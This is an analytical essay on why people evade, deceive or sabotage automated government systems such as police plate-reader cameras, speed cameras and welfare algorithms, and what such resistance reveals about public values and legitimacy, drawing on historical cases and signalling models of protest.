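# Popular resistance to automated government: what noncompliance and sabotage show, and what legitimacy requires

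## What automated administration is and how people resist it

Automated administration is the use of software rules, statistical models or AI to make, recommend or enforce decisions that bind people. Governments use it to fine speeding drivers, grade exams and select welfare claims to investigate. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a paper on public participation in AI policy, reports that US agencies run AI systems that determine whether a family receives food assistance, whether the state takes a child from its home and whom the police watch. Some people subject to these systems evade them, feed them false data or destroy them. Observers disagree about what this resistance shows, and therefore about how much weight governments should give it when deciding whether, and on what terms, AI may govern.

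In the summer of 2026, Brady O'Rourke of Crystal, Minnesota, walked to the busiest street near his home a few times a week and held up a yellow sign in front of a police camera. He had taped the sign to a roof rake, a long pole for scraping snow off a house. The camera, made by Flock Safety, records the number plate of every passing car so that officers can later trace where a driver has been. "I don't want to pay to be surveilled," O'Rourke said (Anderson, 2026, *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*). Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, regularly told people with such concerns to take them to their city council.

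Within three weeks of that story, the police had given up the cameras. The chief, Brian Hubbard, explained the decision in *A Letter from Police Chief Brian Hubbard* (2026), which the city posted on 9 September. According to FOX 9's *Crystal drops Flock cams after community concerns*, Hubbard cited residents' questions and feedback about privacy, data sharing and misuse, some of it from a recent community meeting. The department still held that its six cameras had helped to solve crimes. Ordinary complaints seem to have been the main reason for the decision, and it is hard to tell whether the man with the rake had any effect. It is also not clear that O'Rourke spoke for the town. When the cameras were new to the area, a Crystal resident told the local reporter Sarah Alain that they were a good thing and would help reduce crime.

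### What the machine does

Police cameras are a form of automatic enforcement, in which a machine detects a breach or a wanted vehicle and triggers a penalty or a police stop. The clearest example is a speed camera that issues its own fines. A plate reader is less automatic because an officer still has to act on the alert.

An automatic decision is one the system makes itself, such as how much benefit a claimant gets or what grade a student receives. The best-known example is the 2020 A-level results. When the pandemic stopped the exams that British universities use to select students, an algorithm produced grades instead, and students forced its withdrawal (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026, *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*).

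Elsewhere the system only recommends, giving a score or a ranking to an official who then decides. *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) mentions social workers who used an AI tool that scored the risk of child maltreatment, and who adjusted for scores they thought biased or wrong. An override is an official's decision to depart from an automated system's recommendation.

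Automated administration here includes systems that only advise officials, and Canada's government sets the scope of its rules in much the same way. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that replace an official's judgment and systems that assist it, from fixed rules to advanced AI, as long as the decision directly affects someone's rights, interests or privileges. Even a system that produces a summary for an officer to read while deciding can fall within the rules.

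These differences determine who can resist and how. Anyone on the pavement can obstruct a camera. Benefit claimants who walk away from the system lose the benefit, so they can only dispute the decision or misstate the facts that go into it. Where a system only makes recommendations, the official who receives them is often best placed to resist, and the public may never hear of it.

"Governing AI" is a narrower term than "automated administration". It means an AI system that exercises public authority by making or enforcing decisions, or by steering those of officials. A fixed formula that calculates a pension is automated administration but not governing AI. Much of the evidence about resistance comes from simpler systems like this, so applying its lessons to governing AI requires an argument.

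### Open and hidden, withdrawing, deceiving, destroying

Noncompliance means not doing what a rule or system demands. Most forms of it can be classified by whether the person acts openly or in secret, and by whether the act withdraws something the system needs, deceives the system, or destroys it.

O'Rourke acted openly, and the camera recorded nothing while he stood there but worked as before once he went home. People who sawed down or shot at Flock cameras elsewhere that year committed sabotage, which is deliberate damage to a system's equipment or working.

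Deception takes more forms. Obfuscation is adding misleading or useless data so that true information is hard to find. The browser extension AdNauseam, for example, clicks on ads in the background so that trackers cannot tell which ones interest the user. Data poisoning is supplying data chosen to change how a system that learns from it behaves. A fixed formula does not learn, so people can give it false data but cannot poison it. A workaround is subtler because it meets a system's formal demands while defeating or repairing their effect. When Amazon put AI cameras in its delivery vans, some drivers began braking twice at stop signs, once for the camera and again further on, where they could see the crossing.

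Most deception has to stay hidden to work, but the other forms of resistance can be open or hidden, and the hidden ones are easy to overlook. The political scientist James C. Scott built a theory around hidden resistance, using the concept of "everyday resistance". *Interview with James C Scott* (2020) dates the concept to 1985. It covers quiet, dispersed and disguised acts, such as foot-dragging, false compliance and pilfering, by which people with little power blunt the claims of those above them. In *Everyday Forms Of Resistance*, Scott pairs such acts with open ones that have the same aim. For example, soldiers who want to end a war can desert one at a time or mutiny.

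A case from Malaysia shows how much quiet resistance can achieve. Until 1960 villagers gave the Islamic tithe, a tenth of the harvest, locally and by choice. Then the provincial authorities centralised it and required farmers to register their land and yields. Farmers left fields unregistered, understated their crops, and handed over rice mixed with straw and stones. In Scott's local sample the state received less than a fifth of what the law required, yet there was no riot, petition or protest. Most villagers still gave tithe gifts to poor relatives and neighbours. Scott concluded that they resented the loss of the rice less than the unfairness of the official tithe, which landlords and businessmen escaped and which returned none of the grain to the village poor. Officials could not have learned this from the tithe receipts. Without a separate check on real yields, they could not even have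 told from the receipts that anyone was resisting.

Pi and colleagues make a related distinction. They use "contestation" only for explicit demands on identifiable people in charge, and they gathered 43 cases of it, from lawsuits to street protests. They use "resistance" for getting round a system without calling anyone to account. The distinction is useful, but some acts fit both categories. O'Rourke's sign, for example, blocked the lens and advertised a local campaign to get rid of the cameras.

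### A taxonomy of responses

DeVrio and colleagues looked more broadly, collecting 96 documented cases, from 75 sources, in which people with no direct power over the design or use of an algorithmic system responded to a harm they saw in it. They sorted the 169 separate responses in these cases into nine types and examined how people use, shift or build power in each. In protecting responses, people use power they already have to shield themselves or others, usually from inside the system. In pressuring responses, they shift power away from whoever controls the system, hoping to force a change. In strengthening responses, they build up knowledge, allies or standing for later use.

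| Type of response | Strategy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigating a single harm | Protecting | Social workers adjust a risk score they think wrong |
| Going to law | Pressuring | More than 600,000 Californians sign a ballot initiative on data privacy |
| Investigating | Strengthening | A Rotterdam resident asks for the data behind a welfare-fraud score |
| Impairing the system | Protecting, pressuring | Chinese pupils unplug face-recognition cameras in class |
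| Depriving it of data or users | Protecting, pressuring | Facebook users log out for a week |
| Confusing it | Protecting, pressuring | Chinese protesters post altered copies of videos to get past censorship |
| Complaining to those with more power | Protecting, pressuring | San Diego residents lobby council members about "smart" streetlights |
| Publicising the harm | Pressuring, strengthening | Students and teachers demonstrate against the A-level grades |
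| Organising with others affected | Protecting, strengthening | Opponents of the San Diego streetlights form a coalition |

People who protect themselves from a system tend to get relief sooner than those who press for change, but only within the system's limits. Some users of the travel site Booking.com distrusted its rating formula and manipulated the scores they entered to correct for it, but no one could rate a hotel below 2.5, the lowest score the formula allowed. Pressure more often brings wider change. After the A-level protests, the authorities revoked the algorithm's grades and used teachers' grades instead, although these differed from the grades students would have had if the algorithm had never existed.

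Only three of the nine types, depriving, confusing and impairing, correspond to withdrawing, deceiving and destroying, and the match is loose. DeVrio and colleagues put slashed tyres and unplugged cameras under "impairing", and a sign on a roof rake would presumably go there too. This grouping is reasonable for their purpose, since all of these stop a machine from working, but it is too coarse for judging what an act shows about public values. A person who damages nothing and shows his face is making a different sort of statement from one who cuts down a pole and leaves.

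The collection has two further limits. It includes only documented cases, so it is bound to contain few examples of the resistance Scott describes, which succeeds by leaving no trace. It also includes only cases in which someone perceived a harm and acted in response, which excludes people who cheat a camera merely to avoid a fine. The taxonomy is therefore a good guide to what aggrieved people do, and DeVrio and colleagues do not present it as more than that or try to rate how well the responses work. But it cannot be used to estimate how much evasion comes from grievance, which is a large part of the dispute over resistance.

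Many of the 96 cases also involve private companies. In Arizona, pedestrians slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Waymo was testing and threw rocks at them, because the cars had injured people and nobody had asked residents whether they wanted to take part. Activists in Indiana and Missouri have blocked data centres. Acts like these bear on the legitimacy of automated government only when the target is used to exercise public authority, such as giving people orders or deciding their benefits. That isn't true of robotaxis, or of data centres as such, although *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* treats fights over data-centre sites and resistance to algorithmic policing as parts of one trend, and politically they may well be. Attacks on cameras from Flock, also a private company, do count, because police forces use them to enforce the law.

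### Legitimacy and public values

Arguments about resistance often confuse two senses of legitimacy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates. An authority has accepted legitimacy when people believe it has the right to rule them. The sociologist Max Weber used the word in this descriptive sense because such belief helps to explain why a social order lasts. An authority has justified legitimacy when it actually has the right to rule, whatever people believe. Philosophers differ over what confers that right, but on any account that separates the two senses, popularity is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

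A police force benefits in practice when the public sees it as legitimate. Sahan Journal, a Minnesota news outlet, quoted a statement on discontinuing license plate readers. The statement acknowledged that police work would sometimes be harder without them, but said that using them without the public's trust "costs this city more than it returns". That claim is about whether people trust the use of the cameras, and it leaves open whether the city had the right to install them.

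Widespread refusal is fairly direct evidence that accepted legitimacy is missing. Silence does not establish that it is present, and the authorities would have been wrong to take the silence of the Malaysian villages for consent. Refusal shows that justified legitimacy is missing only if there is also some reason to think that the people refusing are right, or that their refusal itself removes the right to rule. The political theorist David Beetham offers one way to connect refusal to justified legitimacy. He argues that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of their beliefs", meaning the beliefs of the people subject to it. It is not enough that they believe it is legitimate.

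A system is misaligned with public values when there is a lasting gap between what it pursues or imposes and what the people subject to it would endorse on reflection. The gap must last, so a week of anger after a bad news story does not count. A driver's irritation at a speeding fine does not settle the matter, since on reflection the same driver may want the camera there when his children cross the road. Quiet acceptance does not settle it either. The Crystal resident who welcomed the cameras may have known little about who else could search the data. The police decision does not show whether opinion in the town turned as people learned more, which would point to real misalignment, or whether the people who minded most were simply the ones who came to the meeting.

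Views differ on how far resistance can reveal such a gap. Some hold that resistance shows what the public will not accept. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) goes further, arguing from the Dutch campaign against the welfare-fraud system SyRI that once citizens have lost faith in an automated system, only public contestation can restore its legitimacy. Sceptics reply that resistance is a poor guide to public values, because people also resist to save money, to escape a penalty they deserve or because they believe a false rumour, and because those who resist may be few and unrepresentative. Others hold that resistance matters as a check on power whether or not it reflects public opinion. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) takes a similar position, treating people's capacity to refuse unjust or unlawful authority as a structural protection in its own right.

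## The view that resistance reveals what the public will not accept

People who hold this view argue that when many people evade or wreck a system at some risk to themselves, officials can learn something about it that elections and consultations failed to reveal. Historians were the first to support the view, finding shared standards of fairness behind acts that others had attributed to hunger or fury. Economists and political scientists later worked out when officials can learn from such acts and when even a large number of them is uninformative.

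### Standards behind the disorder

The historian E. P. Thompson (1971), in *The Moral Economy of the English Crowd in the Eighteenth Century*, found "some legitimizing notion" in almost every crowd action of the period. The rioters believed that they were defending traditional rights or customs, and their neighbours generally agreed. They thought that farmers should bring their corn to the open market, that the poor should have the first chance to buy it, and that millers and bakers should work for a fair allowance. Thompson called these beliefs the moral economy of the poor, and argued that violations of them set off riots as much as hunger did. He rejected what he called the "spasmodic" view, which explains riots by bad harvests or slumps in trade alone.

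In December 1800 the government introduced an Act that stopped millers from making any flour but wholemeal, which labourers thought too poor to work on. At Horsham in Sussex, a group of women went to a windmill, seized the cloth the miller was using to sift flour, cut it to pieces and threatened to do the same to any replacement. Thompson credits such actions with the repeal of the Act in less than two months. The women's objection was obvious, but the magistrates at Falmouth had more trouble interpreting a raid in 1727, when tin miners broke into the granaries. They doubted that the miners were really short of corn, because most of those who took it gave it away or sold it at a quarter of the price. Thompson thought the magistrates had missed the reasoning behind the raid, and selling cheaply is what one would expect from a crowd that meant to enforce a fair price.

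Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, had already made a similar case for people who destroyed equipment. He argued that much of the wrecking involved no hostility to machines. Scattered weavers and miners without strike funds could not easily stop work together, so they damaged looms, pit gear or the employer's hayricks to win concessions on pay, a practice he called "collective bargaining by riot". Workers who did object to a machine could be quite selective. The Lancashire wreckers of 1778–80 spared spinning-jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which suited only factories. Printers accepted power presses after 1815 with little trouble. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, finds that the machine-breakers of 1811 to 1830 mostly opposed what machinery did to labour and society. They also had sympathisers. In Nottinghamshire nobody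 denounced any Luddites, though many small masters must have known who had broken their frames.

This is good evidence that the wreckers had reasons their neighbours shared, but weaker evidence that an outsider could have worked out those reasons from the damage. If an official had counted broken looms in the 1730s to find out whether weavers accepted looms, he would have got the wrong answer, because the dispute was about wages.

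The political scientist Margaret Levi, in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), describes paying taxes as quasi-voluntary compliance, in which people choose to pay but the state punishes some of those who don't. She argues that people keep paying as long as they believe that the rulers are keeping their side of the bargain and that others are paying too. If refusal spreads while the risk of punishment stays the same, people have probably lost one of those beliefs. Scott's Malaysian villagers, who cheated on a tithe that landlords and businessmen escaped, fit this account well.

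In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert O. Hirschman distinguished two ways dissatisfied people alert an organisation to its failings, leaving (exit) and complaining (voice). An organisation can ignore complaints more easily than departures, but it cannot learn from departures alone why people left. Benefit claimants have no real exit, so if their complaints go unanswered, evasion may be the only response they have left. Officials who dismiss it would then lose their last source of information about what is wrong.

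Bonini and Treré (2024), in *Algorithms of Resistance*, apply the idea of a moral economy to people who work under algorithms. They spent the summer of 2020 with Italian food couriers, whose apps decided who got which shifts. Stefano, a photographer in Livorno who worked as a courier, forgot to cancel a Saturday-night shift with Deliveroo. The app then offered him only slots with few deliveries, and other couriers told him his reliability score had dropped from 100 to 98 per cent. In a WhatsApp group he learned tricks for cancelling a shift without losing points. Deliveroo would presumably call this cheating, but a courier may well think it fair when the penalty is so out of proportion to the lapse. Deliveroo is not a government, and Bonini and Treré say research is still needed on how people resist algorithms in welfare systems and public administration. They also warn against equating active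 users with powerful ones, and against assuming that whoever has less power is in the right.

### Why cost matters

Suppose a city surveys its residents about plate readers. Objecting takes almost no effort, so a resident may object out of mild dislike, or exaggerate in the hope of swaying the council. Brady O'Rourke, by contrast, stood in the street with his sign a few times a week, which showed at least that he thought the matter was worth that much of his time.

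*Information Aggregation in Large Protests* (Ekmekci and Lauermann 2019) turns this intuition into a model. Each citizen has private, imperfect information about whether a policy is good. Some find protesting so burdensome that they never do it, and others find it so easy or enjoyable that they always do. Only the people in between decide based on their information. An official sees the total turnout, which is made noisy by a random number of activists who come whatever they know. How much she can learn depends on the difference between expected turnout under a bad policy and under a good one, divided by the standard deviation of the number of activists.

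Ekmekci and Lauermann show that protest is most informative without effort or risk only if the official and the citizens want much the same thing or the citizens have good information about whether the policy is bad. If the official is far more reluctant to change course than the citizens are, and each citizen's information is weak, then nearly everyone or nearly no one joins such a protest, whatever their information, and turnout contains almost no information about the policy. Turnout is somewhat more informative when protesting takes effort or carries risk, because people whose information points to a bad policy will accept more of either than people whose information points the other way. But people who care enormously turn out regardless, which again makes turnout uninformative.

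An opinion poll can also mislead if respondents answer to get the result they want. But a poll can sample people at random, which no protest does, so it better shows how many people object. Acts that involve risk or sacrifice are better evidence of how strongly some of them object.

How much an act of resistance shows about a person's objection depends on what they lose by it, minus what they gain. Unlike O'Rourke, who had no toll to save, a driver who hides his number plate risks a penalty but also saves the toll, so his act may show only that he thought the saving was worth the risk.

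### Lohmann's model of protest

The political scientist Susanne Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993) sets out the standard account of what a ruler can infer from turnout. Everyone in the model is rational and self-interested, and the argument has four steps.

1. People have private information about a policy. A claimant knows that the computer got her income wrong, for example, but neither the minister nor the other claimants do.
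2. Acting on this information is costly, and if the policy changes, those who stayed at home benefit too. This gives everyone a reason to leave the work to others. Lohmann shows that some people may still find it worthwhile to act, because the leader takes a cue from the size of the movement.
3. Who acts depends on their preferences as well as their information. Some extremists act whatever they know, to manipulate the leader. Others stay at home whatever they know, hoping that she will make an uninformed decision that suits them. Moderates who are nearly indifferent between the policies don't think the cost worth paying. That leaves the activist moderates, who care enough to act but do so only if their own information points to a problem.
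4. The leader knows all this. She subtracts the extremists she would expect to see in any case, estimates how many activist moderates are in the remainder, and changes the policy if that number passes a threshold.

The leader therefore learns more from how far turnout exceeds expectations than from turnout itself. Thirty newcomers at a council meeting may be more informative than two hundred people who come to every meeting. Protest can also fail to reveal real harm. If a system harms many people slightly, they may all belong to the apathetic group, and their information never reaches the leader. People staying at home can be informative too, as Lohmann (1995) points out in *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures*, but only if the leader has some idea of how many would have acted had things been bad.

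Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, used this approach to explain the end of East Germany. She studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. In her reading, the marches undermined the regime by making public what many people had privately known about it, then slowly died out as they had less left to reveal. The case fits the theory but isn't a clean test. Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union had also made protest less dangerous, so the crowds may have grown simply because people were less afraid.

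### When numbers carry no information

A large protest does not always inform a leader. In *Public Protests and Policy Making*, Battaglini (2017) proved that if each citizen's information is too imprecise, a leader cannot learn from protest however many informed citizens there are, even when her interests differ only slightly from theirs. If their information is precise enough given how far their interests differ from hers, a protest can reveal everything they collectively know as the population grows.

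*Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests* (Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, 2020) explains why this happens. A leader who is reluctant to drop a policy, and who cannot bind herself in advance to a rule such as "I will drop it if 500 people sign", will give way only when the turnout convinces her. A citizen deciding whether to sign should therefore assume that the count is already on the verge of convincing her, because only then would his signature matter. Evidence that nearly convinces a reluctant leader is more than enough for the citizen, who needed less convincing to begin with. Unless his own information is strong, he should sign even if his own experience of the policy has been good. If everyone reasons this way, everyone signs, and the leader learns nothing from the signatures. Elections avoid this problem because the law fixes in advance what a given number of votes will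 do.

They tested the theory on 177 people in a laboratory and 721 online. A computer chose between a jar with 60 silver and 40 gold balls and a jar with the proportions reversed. Each "citizen" saw the colour of one ball and could then send a message against choosing the silver jar. A "policy maker" saw only the number of messages and picked a jar. In the high-conflict version, citizens were biased toward gold and policy makers toward silver. Citizens earned 18 dollars if the policy maker correctly picked gold, earned one dollar if she correctly picked silver, and lost two dollars if she was wrong. A citizen who had seen a silver ball could expect to make 6 dollars if the policy maker picked gold and to lose 20 cents if she picked silver, so he had an incentive to send the message anyway.

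Citizens revealed more of their information than the theory predicted, as people usually do in such experiments. Even so, high conflict made the messages less informative, and policy makers heeded them less. The messages improved markedly when citizens in groups of five saw each other's colours before deciding.

Researchers disagree about whether the burden of acting would solve the problem in a large population. Battaglini and colleagues doubt it. When a million people could act, a single act almost never changes the outcome, so anyone for whom acting is a real burden will stay at home whatever he knows. Ekmekci and Lauermann reply that this assumes people care only about themselves. If they also care about others, then as the population grows, the larger number of people who would benefit makes up for the smaller chance of making a difference, and a sizeable share will still act on what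 they know. With very little altruism, informative protest generally disappears in their model too. The view that resistance is informative therefore depends partly on resisters acting for other people as well as themselves. That is plausible for someone campaigning to rid his town of cameras, but less so for a driver who covers his own plate.

The lack of a counter-protest is not much evidence either. Ekmekci and Lauermann find that when citizens can march for or against a policy, one march often dies out because the official responds less to the smaller one, which gives people even less reason to join it. They suggest this is one reason large protests against motorways and airports are common while protests in favour of them are rare. Many people in Crystal may have agreed with the resident who welcomed the cameras but not said so publicly.

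### Forty acts among a thousand people

A small example shows how strong the evidence from resistance can be, and how easily it weakens. Suppose 1,000 people are subject to an automated system and 40 of them resist. From experience elsewhere, officials expected 40 to resist if the system was harmful and 20 if it was not, since some people resist any system.

If each person decides alone and has only a small chance of resisting, the number who resist roughly follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is m, the probability of seeing exactly n is e⁻ᵐmⁿ/n!. To weigh the evidence, one divides the probability of 40 acts under a harmful system by their probability under a harmless one. The factorials cancel, leaving

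(40/20)⁴⁰ × e⁻⁽⁴⁰⁻²⁰⁾ = 2⁴⁰ × e⁻²⁰ ≈ 2,270.

The evidence favours harm by about 2,270 to 1. An official who had put the chance that the system was harmful at 1 per cent should now put it at about 96 per cent. If only 20 people had resisted, the evidence would have favoured harmlessness by about 460 to 1. The evidence favours harm when there are 29 or more acts of resistance and harmlessness when there are 28 or fewer.

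The calculation uses the acts of the 40 resisters, who are only 4 per cent of the population, as evidence of a fact that concerns all 1,000 people. It does not treat the resisters as a majority, and the count does not show whether the other 960 would reject the system if they knew that fact. They might judge that the benefit outweighs the harm.

Now suppose one group carried out all 40 acts. To keep the expected totals at 40 and 20, let the expected number of such groups be one if the system is harmful and one half if it is not. The ratio is then 2 × e⁻⁰·⁵, or about 1.2 to 1, and the official's 1 per cent barely changes. Groups of intermediate size give ratios in between.

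| How people acted | Separate decisions | Odds in favour of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 40 | 2,270 to 1 |
| In pairs | 20 | 48 to 1 |
| In groups of five | 8 | 4.7 to 1 |
| As one group of forty | 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

Officials seldom know for certain which row describes their case, and even a slight doubt can lower the odds sharply. Suppose they are 99 per cent sure that the 40 people acted alone and leave a 1 per cent chance that a single group did everything. The odds then drop from 2,270 to 1 to about 22 to 1, because 40 separate people would almost never all resist a harmless system, whereas a single group of 40 would do so fairly often. If 40 acts occur against a harmless system, a group is nearly always responsible.

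So the view requires that people decide to resist independently, or at least that we have a fair idea of how many separate decisions lie behind the acts. Its best cases do not always meet this condition. Hobsbawm describes bands of militants touring a region and calling workers out of one workshop after another through a mixture of appeals and force. Stefano's tricks came from a group chat, so a count of the couriers using them would partly measure how fast the tips spread.

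People who act together can still provide useful evidence, because they may have pooled what they know. In the jar experiment, a single ball indicated the right jar 60 per cent of the time, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1. A group of five that follows the majority of its balls is right about 68 per cent of the time, or 2.2 to 1. Five people who decided separately and all chose the same jar would give odds of 7.6 to 1. A group that has compared its members' experiences therefore deserves more weight than one person, but much less than five people who reached the same conclusion separately. A group following a leader's instructions may deserve no more weight than the leader alone.

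The view also needs a **known baseline**. The example relied heavily on a figure of 20 habitual resisters, and nobody has that figure for a new system. If officials' best guess is still 20, the true number could easily be 20 higher or lower. When that uncertainty is treated as normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 20, as in Ekmekci and Lauermann's model, 40 acts favour harm by only about 1.6 to 1. Officials can narrow the range by looking at comparable towns or at how often people damage ordinary street equipment. A rise in resistance to the same system over time is often better evidence than any single total, if the penalties and the chance of getting caught have not changed.

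Finally, the view needs a **clear motive**. The calculation compared a harmful system with a harmless one and left out every other reason resistance might double. If a harmless system that had just raised its fines would also provoke 40 people, then 40 acts of resistance, even independent ones, can't show whether the cause was harm or higher fines. Hobsbawm cites an observer who in 1834 accused cotton masters of inciting workers against competitors who had been the first to install bigger machines, so some of what looked like popular anger may have been commercial rivalry. Motive also matters to those in power. *Loud and Clear* (2017), a study of protest and the US Congress, argues that protests with a focused message are more likely to affect policy. The women at Horsham cut up the cloth used to make the flour they refused to eat, and told the miller why. But if someone saws down a camera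 pole at night and leaves it by the road, it could be the work of a person who objects to surveillance, a driver with unpaid fines or a bored teenager.

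## The view that resistance is a poor guide to public values

Sceptics accept that people have reasons for evading or destroying a system, but doubt that officials can infer those reasons from the act, or infer the values of the whole public from the few who act. People often break a rule simply because they benefit, and the people most able to break it may have little in common with those it harms.

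### When breaking a rule pays

The standard account of rule-breaking comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), he assumed that a person commits an offence when he expects to gain more from it than from using his time in some other way. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery. If an offence is worth Y to the offender, the chance of punishment is p, and the punishment is as bad as losing a sum f, his expected utility is

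pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where U converts money into well-being. For someone who is indifferent to risk and has nothing better to do, this reduces to a simple rule: offend if Y is greater than p × f. On this account, offenders need not have different motives from anyone else. They just face different costs and benefits.

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the same reasoning to tax in *Income Tax Evasion* (1972). Their taxpayer decides how much income to declare, knowing that an audit would bring a penalty on whatever he leaves out. In *The Theory of Tax Evasion* (2005), Sandmo compares this to choosing an investment portfolio, with undeclared income as the risky asset. The taxpayer hides at least some income if the chance of an audit times the penalty rate is lower than the tax rate. With a 30 per cent tax and a 60 per cent penalty, he hides some if the chance of an audit is below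 one in two. Real audits are far rarer than that, so the model doesn't easily explain why so many people pay, although part of the reason is that many employers report wages directly to the tax office.

Speed cameras in Ricany, a town outside Prague, time each car over a stretch of several hundred metres, and the authorities ticket the owner of any car measured at 14 km/h or more above the limit. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, put the lower fine at about $39, or 3.5 per cent of average monthly pay, which implies a wage of around $7 an hour. Suppose the stretch is 500 metres long and the limit is 50 km/h. Driving at 65 saves just over eight seconds, worth about 1.6 cents at that wage. For a driver who cares only about the time, speeding is worthwhile if he thinks the chance of a ticket is below about 1 in 2,400. If he is late or enjoys driving fast, speeding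 might be worth 50 cents to him, which makes it worthwhile if he thinks the chance is below 1 in 78.

Another driver gains nothing from the speed itself but thinks the cameras are an abuse of power and enjoys defying them. Becker counts an offender's gain as "monetary plus psychic", so this satisfaction is part of Y. If it is worth 50 cents to him, he speeds in the same circumstances as the driver who is late, and the camera records two identical offences. The model therefore allows for principled resistance, but it shows why an official cannot recognise it from the offence alone.

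When someone disables a speed camera, p, the probability that it catches a speeding driver, falls to zero for everybody. Any driver who would gain from speeding can then do so without risking a fine from that camera, whether he supports cameras or opposes them. This happened when people cut down speed cameras in Ontario.

Drivers in Oxfordshire took such an opportunity in August 2010, when the county switched off its 72 fixed cameras because it had lost 40 per cent of its road safety grant. The press covered the decision widely. Counters at four sites kept recording offences, and *Oxfordshire speed camera switch-off* (Safer Roads (Berkshire), 2010) reported that even the most conservative analysis showed offending up 2.9 to 4 times after a month. Four sites and 32 days are not much evidence, but the case is useful because the extra offenders had no new grievance to explain their speeding.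 The speed limits had not changed, and the county had acted to save money, not to answer a protest. *Rise in speeding offences leads to return of Oxfordshire cameras* (McDonnell, 2011) reported that the county's cameras were back in operation on 1 April 2011.

Getting a speeding ticket made drivers in Ricany less likely to speed again. Dušek and Traxler had records of 26 million rides there by more than 1.3 million cars, including rides within the limit. They compared cars whose fastest ride was just below the ticket threshold with cars that had just exceeded it. Since the police had never published the threshold, the two groups of drivers should have been much alike. A ticket cut the share of rides over the limit from 30 to 20 per cent and the chance of another ticket by 70 per cent, and the change lasted for at least two years. More than doubling the fine had little additional effect. These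 results depart somewhat from Becker's account, in which a fully informed driver would learn nothing from a ticket, but they are consistent with drivers having underestimated the risk.

German police occasionally announce days of mass speed checks, accompanied by a media campaign about the dangers of speeding. Bauernschuster and Rekers (2019), in *Speed Limit Enforcement and Road Safety*, found that accidents and casualties fell by 8 per cent on those days and that the effect then vanished. Drivers seem to have slowed down to avoid fines and ignored the safety message. It would be a mistake to treat ordinary speeding like this as evidence of what drivers think of cameras. Even so, a driver who slows down after a ticket may still object to the camera and comply only to avoid another fine.

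### Who finds it worth acting

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people with a common interest often fail to act on it. A member of a group will pay for something that benefits the whole group only if his own share of the benefit exceeds the cost. Somebody's share may be large enough in a small group with a lot at stake, but no one's is in a large group, so each member leaves the work to the others unless the group can compel or reward contributions.

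Suppose a camera costs each of 50 van drivers $200 a year in fines and gives each of 20,000 residents safety worth $1 a year. The residents gain $20,000 and the drivers lose $10,000, so the camera is worth having even without counting the revenue from fines. But if pressing the council takes $150 worth of a person's time, any driver would find it worth doing alone and no resident would, so the council hears from the drivers rather than the residents.

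Safety gains are spread thinly across the population. About 40,000 people die in vehicle collisions in the United States each year, according to *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (2025), a study of New York City. If cameras prevented a tenth of those deaths, they would save 4,000 lives a year but lower the average resident's annual risk by only about 1 in 85,000. Few people would give up an evening for a reduction that small. The exceptions are mostly people who have already lost someone in a crash, for whom the harm is concentrated.

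How well groups organise can also affect the rules that people resist. Delhaye, Proost and Rousseau (2015), in *Catching or Fining Speeders*, modelled lobbying by car drivers and by vulnerable road users. The expected fine was higher when only the vulnerable users lobbied than when only the drivers' interests counted. A driver who thinks a fine is excessive may therefore be reacting to another group's success at organising, and the level of the fine is no better a guide to public values than his anger.

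Olson's argument is also a problem for the sceptics, because it implies that selfish drivers would rarely destroy cameras. In just under four years, about 48,000 cars in Ricany received some 56,000 tickets. Even at the lower fine, the tickets total over $2 million, but only about $45 per ticketed car. A driver who wrecked the cameras would have risked prosecution to save about that much, plus a few seconds a day, while strangers got the rest of the benefit. He would do better to wait for someone else to do it. Self-interest explains why a driver covers his own number plate much better than it explains why he attacks a camera. Unless he has an unusual number of fines, a saboteur probably has another motive, which could be conviction but could also be excitement or revenge.

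### Who is able to resist

The people a system harms most may be the least able to resist it. Someone who lives on benefits depends on payments that the agency can stop. Scott's Malaysian villagers could understate their harvest because officials had no good way to check it, but a claimant can't understate her wages if her employer reports them. She may not even know that a computer made the decision.

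The same penalty also hurts poorer people more. Suppose two people object equally strongly to a system and each stands to lose $500 for defying it. One lives on $1,000 a month and the other on $10,000. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, a common assumption in economics, the loss hurts the poorer person more than 13 times as much. If only the richer person resists, the difference reflects their incomes rather than the strength of their objections.

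Ranking systems by the amount of resistance they meet can therefore misjudge which is more harmful. A camera might annoy 100 drivers, 40 of whom find a way round it, while a benefits system wrongly cuts payments to 1,000 people, ten of whom manage to resist. An official who responds to the number of acts will deal with the camera first. If the ten then give up, the benefits system may still be just as harmful. If people cannot resist when a system harms them, she should expect the same number of acts whether or not it does, so the absence of resistance is no evidence that the system is harmless.

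### Equal votes and unequal acts

The democratic objection would hold even if every saboteur were sincere. Elections give each voter one vote, and courts are meant to hear each side under the same rules, but sabotage gives influence to whoever is willing to break the law. If 6,000 residents vote to keep a camera and 4,000 vote to remove it, one of the 4,000 can still cut it down. The 6,000 can't put up their own camera that issues valid fines. Because sabotage can only remove things, it would favour the opponents even if both sides were equally willing to break the law.

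Votes don't reflect how strongly people feel, and the 4,000 may care far more than the 6,000, but sabotage is a poor way to correct for this. Whether someone commits sabotage depends as much on their tolerance for risk and feelings about property as on how strongly they object to the system. The leader in Lohmann's model can discount the extremists she expects to see in a crowd, but a council can't discount a saboteur in the same way because he has already knocked down the camera.

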